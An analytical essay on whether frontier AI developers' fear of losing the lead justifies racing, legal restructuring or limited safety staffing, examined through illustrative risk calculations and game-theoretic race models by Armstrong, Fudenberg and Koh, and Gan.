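# Does the risk of losing the lead to rivals justify an AI developer's choices about speed and structure?

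## The argument for staying ahead, and what it must show

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Many people who work at these companies believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, either because someone uses it for a cyberattack or a biological weapon or because its developers lose control of it. One reason they often give for building it anyway is that somebody less careful would otherwise get there first. The stay-ahead argument applies this reasoning to speed: a careful developer should not slow down, because a less careful rival would then lead.

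Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, calls its own existence "a calculated bet" in a passage that Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes. If powerful AI "is coming regardless", Anthropic reasons, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. This argument combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

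### The premises

To get from the bet to a refusal to slow down, a developer needs all of the following:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever this developer does.
2. Who leads affects the risk of catastrophe.
3. This developer is safer than its rivals.
4. Slowing down would cost it the lead.
5. It will use the lead for safety when that matters.

The lead here is the time a rival would need to match the most capable developer's current model. A developer's safety advantage is how much lower the risk of catastrophe is if it leads than if a rival does.

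The claim that someone will build powerful AI anyway can mean that nothing could stop the technology, even if governments and companies all tried, or only that a developer's rivals would continue if it slowed down alone. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, disputes the stronger claim with a list of valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or moral concern, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. She notes that the American drug regulator barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also holds that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technologies follow money and regulation changes where the money is. These are good points against fatalism, but most of Grace's cases involve a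 regulator, a law or a strong taboo, and a company deciding about its next model controls none of these. The company needs only the weaker claim to refuse a unilateral slowdown, in which one developer delays training or release while its rivals are free to continue. That claim gives it no reason to oppose a law that slows everyone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risks of AI are not fixed but depend on what developers do. In his account, whether criminals can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developer built. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. It is plausible that who leads matters this much if the problems are moderately hard, but much less so if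 they are very easy or very hard. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient, so a failure of control is unlikely whoever leads. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system far more capable than its makers, and even a careful leader protects no one. The leader's identity makes a large difference to the risk of losing control only in the intermediate scenario, where safety is achievable with a great deal of work. Anthropic did not claim to know which scenario is the real one.

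Whether a developer would lose its lead by slowing down depends on how long the lead is. CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* (2026) quotes Amodei's November essay, in which he writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a delay of one season could well lose a developer first place. But the developer would also have only a few months for safety work when the dangerous moment comes. Anyone who argues that leads are too short to survive a slowdown now needs to explain how such a short lead will allow enough safety work later.

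Anthropic's 2023 case for working at the frontier rested on a different consideration. The company argued that many serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers far behind the frontier would be studying the wrong systems. This is a reason to stay near the front, but not to be first. In the forum discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter recalled an Anthropic employee distinguishing between being near the front, which keeps the research relevant, and being at the actual front, which would speed up the race. The remark is second-hand and its author is unnamed, so it is poor evidence of company policy, but the reasoning seems correct.

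### Three uses of the claim

Developers can cite the risk of losing their lead to rivals to refuse a slowdown, justify a change of legal control, or resist moving staff and computing power to safety. They need different evidence to support each of these decisions.

The most familiar use of the stay-ahead argument is to refuse a slowdown. Amodei's November essay describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. Only the first is a stay-ahead argument, in its national version. A developer can also reject a halt and still favour going more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), published two months earlier, he called building too fast reckless and asked for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability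 so that safety work can keep up. Some developers also build the stay-ahead argument into their safety commitments. A competitor-contingent commitment is a safety promise that applies only if rivals are behind or have taken similar measures, and Anthropic's policy moved in that direction in 2026.

A developer needs a longer argument to justify a change of legal control. The developer says that training frontier models takes enormous sums, that investors will not supply them under the present structure, and that without them it will fall behind. The main case is OpenAI's conversion of its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Even if the developer is right about the money, it still has to show that it will be as careful under its new controllers as under its old ones, because the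 old structure may have been part of what made it careful.

People inside a company can also use the claim to argue against moving researchers and chips from capability work to safety work, on the grounds that each move weakens the company's position in the race. Both this kind of move and a change in legal structure are often called restructuring, but a company can do either without the other. Anthropic acted against the claim in November 2026, when it moved more than 100 staff to safety, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Moving resources to safety also sets a company back less than the claim suggests, because some safety work improves the product. Anthropic observed in 2023 that methods for making models more helpful and honest are often economically valuable as well.

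### A test with made-up numbers

A small calculation shows how the premises trade off against one another. Its figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how to measure the actual quantities.

Imagine one developer and one group of rivals. Let p be the chance that the developer leads, when it matters, if it goes at full speed, and q the chance if it slows. Let R be the risk of catastrophe if a rival leads. Let c be the risk if this developer leads after going at full speed, and d the risk if it leads after slowing. Then:

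Total risk at full speed = pc + (1 − p)R = R − p(R − c)

Total risk after slowing = qd + (1 − q)R = R − q(R − d)

So slowing lowers total risk if q(R − d) is greater than p(R − c), where R − c is the developer's safety advantage at full speed and R − d is its advantage after slowing.

If R = 30%, c = 20%, d = 10% and p = 50%, total risk at full speed is 25%. The developer's advantage of 10 percentage points, multiplied by its 50% chance of leading, puts total risk 5 points below the 30% it would be if the rival were certain to lead. After slowing, the advantage is 20 points, so slowing reduces total risk as long as q stays above 25%. The developer could therefore lose nearly half of its chance of leading and still reduce total risk.

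If the developer is instead much safer than its rivals, with c = 10% and d = 5% and the other numbers unchanged, total risk at full speed is 20%. The developer's safety advantage at full speed is 20 points, or 10 when multiplied by its 50% chance of leading. After slowing, the advantage is 25 points, so q must now stay above 40%. Slowing therefore reduces total risk only if the developer loses less than a fifth of its chance of leading.

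The reason is easier to see if one rearranges the condition:

q(c − d) > (p − q)(R − c)

The left side is the safety gained when the developer slows and still leads, and the right side is the safety lost when slowing lets a rival take the lead. A developer that is already very safe has little to gain from slowing (5 points in the example, compared with 10 before) and much to lose if a rival takes the lead (20 points, compared with 10). The stay-ahead argument is therefore strongest for a developer that is already much safer than its rivals. For a developer no safer than its rivals, the right side is zero, so any slowdown that makes its own models safer is worthwhile, provided it keeps some chance of leading.

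The same formula helps show what Amodei changed his mind about. In his September essay he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. On that view, c and d were nearly equal, so slowing down would have done little to reduce the risk. By 2026 he thought that safety researchers could learn a lot from current models and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which implies a large gap between c and d. He also wanted developers to slow down together. In the simplest case, that leaves q equal to p, and the condition reduces to d being less than c.

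The test also applies to a change of legal control. Suppose that new investors would raise a developer's chance of leading from 40% to 50%, with R at 30%, but that their influence would raise the developer's own risk from 10% to 15%. Total risk would rise slightly, from 22% to 22.5%, even though the developer would be more likely to lead.

The test leaves out a lot. First, it treats R as fixed when the developer slows, but rivals react. With the first set of numbers, if slowing reduces q to 30%, total risk falls from 25% to 24%, so slowing is worthwhile. But if a rival sees an opportunity and cuts corners, raising R to 33%, total risk rises to 26.1% and slowing does harm. If the rival instead adopts safety methods that the slower developer publishes, and R falls to 28%, slowing reduces total risk even when q falls to 20%.

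One of the main disagreements about Anthropic is which way rivals react to it. Amodei says his strategy, the "Race to the Top", means setting an example that the market then pushes others to copy, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take an interest in it. He concedes that this works better for a company in the lead and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing in order to lead by example draws others into racing on both safety and capability, and that it could set the example from second place. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief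 executive, agreeing with Amodei's September call for pacing, but agreeing is easy, so this is almost no evidence about R.

The test also includes only the leader's risk, as though whoever comes second could do no damage. At the other extreme, the developer and its rival would each carry an independent risk of catastrophe, whatever order they arrive in. With the first set of numbers, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster would then be 44% if the developer goes at full speed and 37% if it slows, and its place in the race would make no difference. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. A leader might use its position to protect others against a rival's later model, and Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against the careless kind. But the argument for staying ahead would have to show this as well.

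### Every developer can believe it is the careful one

The test takes c and R as given, but in practice the developer supplies both and has a strong motive to flatter itself. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote of his former colleagues that "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", in posts that NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reproduces. He granted that they understood the stakes but complained that this belief had locked them into the race.

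This reasoning goes wrong when two developers think alike. Suppose that both actually carry a risk of 20% at full speed and 10% after slowing, and that each starts with an even chance of leading. Each believes that its own figures are 10% and 5% and that the other's is 30%. On these beliefs, each should refuse any slowdown that takes its chance of leading to 40% or below. Both therefore race, sincerely believing that this is safer, even though neither has a safety advantage and either could lower the total risk by slowing.

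Coxon's testimony is limited because, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports, he told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared what would happen as the pressure grew, and he thought people were using an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify speed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he thought the risk from present models was low. His figure covers AI as a whole, so it isn't an estimate of Anthropic's own c. Still, a company has little basis for assuming its c is small if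 it has no plan for the systems it worries about most.

Defenders of the stay-ahead argument can fairly reply that a convenient belief may still be true. One developer may really be the safest, and its staff would sound just as self-serving when they said so. The objection does mean, however, that the claim needs evidence from outside the company. Embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with access inside a developer similar to an employee's, could supply some, and Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But an evaluator inside one company can at best estimate that company's risk. To estimate its safety advantage over rivals, someone has to look inside the rivals as well.

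### A developer that needs investors may never spend its lead

On this argument, a lead is worth protecting only if the developer will one day give some of it up for safety. In his notes on Anthropic's 2023 statement, Andy Matuschak complained that the company had nowhere discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to accelerate. He thought that if Anthropic meant to resist this pressure, it owed readers a long explanation of how. The pressure has since grown. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and reached a valuation of $2 trillion on the first day, before settling at around $1.3 trillion. Karpf had pointed out in September that Amodei was asking for restraint while his own company was winning.

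However, investors do not punish every act of caution. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced a six-week delay to the company's next model, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped on the news. One reaction to one short delay tells us little about how investors would react to a delay long enough to lose first place. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though this is the company's own account. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that means giving something up, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

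Even a company with the best intentions would have to recognise when to stop. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why the company would notice this in time, and it is hard to find one. A developer can always tell itself that the really dangerous model is the next one, and that its lead will be worth more then. The natural remedy is to name in advance the finding that would trigger a slowdown. Anthropic said in 2023 that it planned to make such commitments.

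### The payoffs need not be those of an arms race

People who make the stay-ahead argument usually picture an arms race, in which each side would prefer that nobody built weapons but thinks it too dangerous to be the only one without them. Grace's main contribution is to ask whether AI has that structure. She compares three simple games in which each player chooses whether to build, and building lowers a player's payoff by one unit.

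In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth ten units. In what she calls the suicide race, everyone loses ten units if anyone builds. In the "safety-or-suicide race", building brings destruction with a probability of 50%, and otherwise the arms race goes on as before. These are the payoffs to one player, "you":

| | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
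|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, a player should build regardless of what its rival does. In the suicide race, it should never build, even if its rival does. In the mixed game, it should match its rival, because building is better if the rival builds (−6 rather than −10) and holding back is better if the rival holds back (0 rather than −1). If both players hold back, neither has a reason to switch, so they need only enough communication to trust each other, and no enforcement.

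With Grace's payoffs, building is always the better choice when the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never when it is above 90%. In between, the better choice is to match your rival. She stresses that the payoffs are made up and that extinction would be a loss of far more than ten units. If it were a loss of a hundred, building when your rival doesn't would stop being worthwhile at a chance of destruction of about 8%. The upper limit would stay at 90%, however, which gives some support to the argument for staying ahead. Once your rival is certain to build, the danger is there whatever you do, so you may as well try to win. But this follows from the game's assumption that two builders are no more dangerous than one. In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because he can sprint "more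 carefully than Bob". She listed things that could change the right move, including how much the danger rises when more parties speed up, how much safety a slower pace adds, and how bad it is to come second.

Her stronger evidence comes from a more detailed model, in which each player divides its effort between capability and safety. More capability work raises a player's chance of winning, and each side's safety work also helps the other, though to a lesser extent. Grace then picks settings that seem to clearly favor racing. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is somewhat more likely to spoil a good outcome, and it puts all its effort into capability. Moving from no safety work to full safety work lowers your chance of winning from 50% to zero. Even so, your best choice in the model is to put everything into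 safety and lose, because half of your safety work reaches the rival, and a rival's victory with some safety is better than your own victory with hardly any.

Grace does not rate these models highly. She claims only that they are better than the intuitions behind racing, and that whether to speed up or slow down depends on details nobody has established. In her example, the critical detail is the 50% of safety work that carries over. A defender of racing can reply, as Grace's imagined opponent does, that rivals may never use the research. This reply is especially awkward for Anthropic, because Amodei's Race to the Top depends on other companies adopting Anthropic's published safety methods. The more confident he is that they will, the less Anthropic needs to win. He could respond with the 2023 point that a developer far behind the frontier would have little worth adopting, but that is again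 a reason to stay close to the front rather than to lead.

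## What models of a race say about one developer slowing alone

Whether a slowdown lowers total risk depends partly on how rivals respond. Game theorists try to derive these responses instead of assuming them. They specify the players, their possible choices and the payoffs, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Three such models apply to a developer deciding whether to slow down. They differ on whose AI can cause a catastrophe: only the winner's, only the most capable AI at the time, or any developer's. Much of what they imply about slowing alone follows from this assumption.

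### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

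A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much the team minds a rival winning. An e of 0.4 means that the team regards a rival's success as 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can stay behind, which is worth (1 − e)s to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. Overtaking is better if

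s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e

The leader can keep its safety level as high as Δ/e without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake. If its lead, Δ, is at least e, it can maintain full safety.

If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.4, the leader keeps safety at 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. The second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to win, and it does just as well by staying behind, because 60% of 0.5 is also 0.3. If the teams loathed each other so much that e was 1, a leader with the same lead would keep safety at only 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

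This supports the argument for staying ahead. A developer with a bigger lead will use it to make its AI safer, even if it isn't especially virtuous, because it wants its own AI to work.

But what if the leader goes further and slows down more than its lead allows? Armstrong and colleagues look only at equilibria, but their payoffs give an answer. Suppose that the leader commits to a level of safety, and the second team sees this and takes no more risk than it needs to win:

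| Leader's safety | Second team's response | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stays behind | 50% |
| 0.6 | Overtakes with safety of almost 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.7 | Overtakes with safety of almost 0.5 | 50% |
| 1.0 | Overtakes with safety of almost 0.8 | 20% |

A small slowdown by the leader raises the risk of disaster, because a team that has skimped more on safety then wins. A large slowdown more than halves the risk, because the second team can then win without skimping much. The leader would still narrowly prefer not to slow down, since winning at 50% risk is worth 0.5 to it and losing to a fairly safe rival is worth 0.48. A developer that cared only about avoiding disaster would choose the large slowdown.

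These results depend on the second team noticing the slowdown and believing it. If it still expected a close race and kept its safety at 0.3, a leader that switched to full safety would lose, and the chance of disaster would be 70%. A developer that plans to slow down alone therefore has good reason to say so publicly and in a way rivals can check.

Some measures also increase the safety that a given lead allows. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to the model, under which developers promise to give away a share of any enormous profits. If both teams pledge half of the prize to causes that they value as highly as their own profits, e falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so a lead of 0.2 is enough for full safety. However, they design the clause to take effect only if every competitor has joined, so one developer can't use it alone.

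Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that disaster can be more likely when teams know one another's capabilities. With two teams, an e of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows them all. When the teams know that the race is close, the leader has to cut corners on safety to stay in front. More teams also raise both chances in this case, to 80% and 83% with five teams.

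### When two firms would hold back without being told to

In the 2013 model, each team makes one choice and cannot change it, but real developers can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written in September after Amodei's first essay on pacing, models when profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate that stays level or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm crossed the threshold. Until then,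 a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β.

In the simplest case, both firms start level at the threshold and the danger above it is constant. They can pace, advancing along the threshold at speed g in complete safety, or they can race.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains an extra 1 − g of capability per unit of time. Its rival gains the same, so each firm's profits grow faster by only (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than this, both firms earn more by racing and cannot sustain pacing.

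Now consider a firm whose rival will race whatever it does. By racing too, it gains (1 − g)α, because its own restraint would not have slowed the rival. The hazard therefore has to be higher before slowing down is worthwhile. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

| Hazard from racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing |
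| Above 1 | Only pacing |

When the danger grows with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh instead use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally bad. The three regions are otherwise the same.

In the middle region, both firms would rather pace, but each will do so only if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is exactly at the threshold and its rival is slightly behind. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, the leader can slow down until it does, and both remain safe indefinitely. If the rival will keep racing, slowing down gives only a short safe interval, and the leader loses its lead. The leader's payoff is then 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a firm that maximises profit would still refuse to slow down.

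This fits quite well with what developers say about their own position. The leader's refusal to slow down also depends heavily on what it believes about its rival, since the same leader in the same position should slow down if it expects the rival to follow. In the cooperative outcome, the leader gives up its lead by waiting for the other firm to catch up, which helps make the arrangement stable.

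In this model, when the danger is high, a leader at the threshold gains by holding back for a while even if its rival always races. So a developer can justify racing by citing its rivals only if the danger is moderate. By this reasoning, a developer that says racing is extremely dangerous should sometimes slow down alone, out of self-interest.

If capability is already far above the threshold, however, the leader races on even under the strategy that would otherwise produce pacing, because safety would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime. Nobody knows where today's AI stands relative to any such threshold, or whether a single threshold is a good description.

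Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. Pressure from investors for quick returns therefore makes a developer more likely to race. The firms in their model count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about everyone else's losses.

### Hidden progress makes holding back harder

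AI companies usually finish and test a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a version in which a firm's progress stays invisible to its rival for a fixed time and affects profits and danger only after that.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. By the time its rival sees the result, the cheating firm has a lead of (1 − g) times the delay. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the lead is three months of work at full speed. The rival can start racing in response but can't catch up, so the cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster strikes.

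By their formula, with the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing forever is worth 0.40 to each firm. Cheating is worth 0.34 if the rival sees it at once, but almost 0.42 if the rival takes very long to see it. Cheating therefore becomes worth more than pacing beyond some critical delay, and neither firm can then trust the other. The delay matters mainly when the hazard is in the middle region. At low hazard, firms can't sustain pacing however open they are, and at high hazard they can sustain it despite any delay.

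Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator. Armstrong and colleagues find that more information increases the danger, but they model a different kind of information. Their teams learn how close the race is before making a single, final choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether their rival is keeping to a safe pace while they can still respond. An evaluator who confirmed that a company was keeping to an agreed pace, without publishing how far ahead or behind it was, might provide the useful information while withholding much of the harmful kind.

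### The price of one more month

Neither model quantifies the pressure to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by the Texas A&M University economist Gan, tries to estimate it.

Gan models three identical developers, which he calls labs. His "takeoff period" starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A lab that devotes more to capability research reaches the end of the takeoff period sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A year's lead over a rival multiplies the lab's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

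All three labs add to the danger, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Slowing down reduces the danger by giving safety knowledge more time to build up before AI becomes very capable, but it also increases the danger by lengthening the time spent with each dangerous model. In Gan's main scenario, the reduction is larger.

He then asks how much a month of delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe before a lab accepts it. He calls this the hurdle and measures it in cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. When the risk is small, a hurdle of 1% means that the delay must lower the probability of catastrophe by about one percentage point.

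If a rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab gains on another, and the only cost of a month's delay is that profits arrive a month later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that lowers the value of the profits by about 0.25%, so the delay is worthwhile if its benefit exceeds that amount.

A racing lab's hurdle is 8.3%, or 33 times as high. For N labs, Gan derives it as

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

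where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, the first term is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75% and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%.

The first term contains an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than whoever causes it. When one lab speeds up, the added hazard threatens all three labs, but the lab considers only the threat to itself. It ignores two thirds of the damage, so a delay has to be three times as useful before the lab accepts it. The second term comes from the contest. A month's delay gives both rivals a better chance of winning the prize, which matters a great deal to the lab but not to the industry as a whole, because somebody wins the prize anyway.

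The two forces strengthen each other. Without the contest, the hurdle would be 0.75% and the probability of catastrophe 12%. If each lab took full account of the hazard its own research adds but still competed for the prize, the hurdle would be 2.75% and the probability 33%. With both forces, the labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, finish the takeoff period in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the shared rule that is best for the labs jointly, they would spend 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% risk.

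The 75% and the 18 months are scenario inputs, not estimates. Gan takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. He also assumes that racing labs use half of their computing power for capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that behavior. The 8.3% is therefore how strong competitive pressure would have to be for labs to behave this way in such a dangerous scenario, not a measurement of actual pressure.

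The hurdle depends heavily on the inputs. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a racing lab's hurdle is 1.7%, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. If that risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces the assumed behaviour, because labs would spend more than half on capability research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%, though the survey questions did not assume a full-speed takeoff.

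The 69 months should not be taken too literally either, because the labs in Gan's model gain nothing from serving customers in the meantime and so lose little by waiting a very long time. If the common rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, its best result would be a 30-month takeoff period with a 47% risk. Despite these limits, the model still supports the qualitative claim that labs that compete for a prize and share a danger will individually turn down delays they would accept as a group.

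### Why safety audits alone do not slow the race

Checking a racing lab's safety work does not change its hurdle. Gan applies this to the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, and finds that each lab would have the same reason to hurry as before.

More safety work can make the race faster. If every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, each step would be less dangerous, and labs would respond by raising the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, all that remained. The risk would still fall, from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%. Similarly, if safety research were 25% more productive, labs would speed up enough to cancel about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

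A fall from 75% to 54% would still be well worth having. Gan also leaves out what auditors do and models only the safety spending they might bring about. An auditor who could stop a training run would in practice be setting a speed limit, even if the agreement didn't call it one.

Gan finds that the race would also disappear if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use what they published, so this is more an explanation of what drives the race than a proposal.

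### One lab slowing alone

Gan also calculates what happens when one lab slows down and the other two respond in their own interest. All three start at 50% capability research and a 75% risk:

| Slower lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all follow the same rule | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
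| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One lab slowing alone achieves 27% to 30% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Gan stresses how small this share is, and he is right from a policy designer's point of view. But for a developer deciding for itself, the relevant comparison is with not slowing at all. In every row, one lab slowing alone lowers total risk, by as much as 18 percentage points.

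By Gan's formulas, slowing to 10% would delay the lab's arrival by about ten months and reduce its chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 19%. Slowing to 0.06% would reduce that chance to about 1%. These are good commercial reasons to refuse, but a lab in this model that cared only about preventing a catastrophe would slow down even if it knew that its rivals would carry on.

The rivals in the table also slow down a little, because with one competitor falling out of contention, the other two have less to gain from another month's head start. But if the assumed prize were much smaller compared with the rest of each lab's business, a modest slowdown by one lab would make the others speed up. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so we can't use it to predict how real rivals would respond.

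Most of the benefit instead comes from the model's assumption that each of the three labs contributes a third of the total hazard, so the slower lab's third almost disappears. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, only the most capable AI is dangerous. A firm that is behind therefore does not directly reduce the danger by slowing down, and a leader that slows reduces it only until a rival overtakes it. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better if the main worry is a single decisive system, and the three-lab model fits better if the main worry is that several companies might each lose control of an AI.

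### What a single lab could promise

A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), considers one lab that promises both never to exceed a certain monthly hazard and never to fall more than 12 months behind its full-speed schedule. The 12 months stand for its lead. The rival isn't in the model, so it cannot react.

Nobody knows how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety knowledge, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the lab's computing power, so the minimum is about 17 months. The lab has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could keep both promises.

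Gan also describes a plan that works when research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Because computing power quadruples in a year, the lab then needs only an eighth of its total for capability research instead of half, and it can keep using the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which the plan works, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. A serious drawback is that customers get no service until the takeoff period is over.

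This makes the idea of using a lead for safety somewhat more specific than the stay-ahead argument usually does. The lab uses its lead early, before its AI becomes very dangerous, rather than in a last-minute pause. But the plan needs a long lead. The 12-month figure comes from an estimate of how long a rival country would need to catch up if the leading country stopped, while Amodei puts the gap between American companies at a few months. With a three-month lead, Gan's formulas imply that safety research would have to be about 11% more productive than his scenario assumes for the same plan to work. A single company with a short lead could not safely make both promises.

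### Whether any of the models has a careful developer in it

The stay-ahead argument depends on one developer being safer than its rivals. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader is safer than the team behind it (0.5 against 0.3 in the first example), but it is safer because it is ahead. If the two teams swapped capabilities, they would also swap safety levels, and the world would be no better or worse off.

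Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity (e) and mention different levels only as a possible refinement. If the levels differed, the second team's enmity would limit the leader's safety, because the second team decides whether to overtake. With a lead of 0.2, a leader can keep safety of only 0.2 if its rival has an e of 1, but can keep full safety if its rival has an e of 0.2. Oddly, it would then be better for the team with less enmity to come second.

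This doesn't refute the argument for staying ahead, because safety-minded developers worry about a rival that ignores or underestimates the danger, and the model contains no such team. However much enmity its teams feel, they all fear a disaster equally and know exactly how much risk they are taking.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on how far the most capable AI exceeds a threshold that neither firm can move, not on which firm built it. In Gan's model, the labs are also identical and the prize is purely commercial, so which lab wins has no effect on the probability of catastrophe.

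As a rough way to add a careful lab to Gan's model, suppose that one lab contributes half as much hazard as each of the other two. If all three keep their original speeds, the total risk is about 69%. If the careful lab slows enough to eliminate its own contribution, and its rivals don't respond, the risk falls to about 60%. Slowing helps less than it would for an ordinary lab, but it still helps. Racing would be justified only if the careful lab's lead also made its rivals less dangerous.

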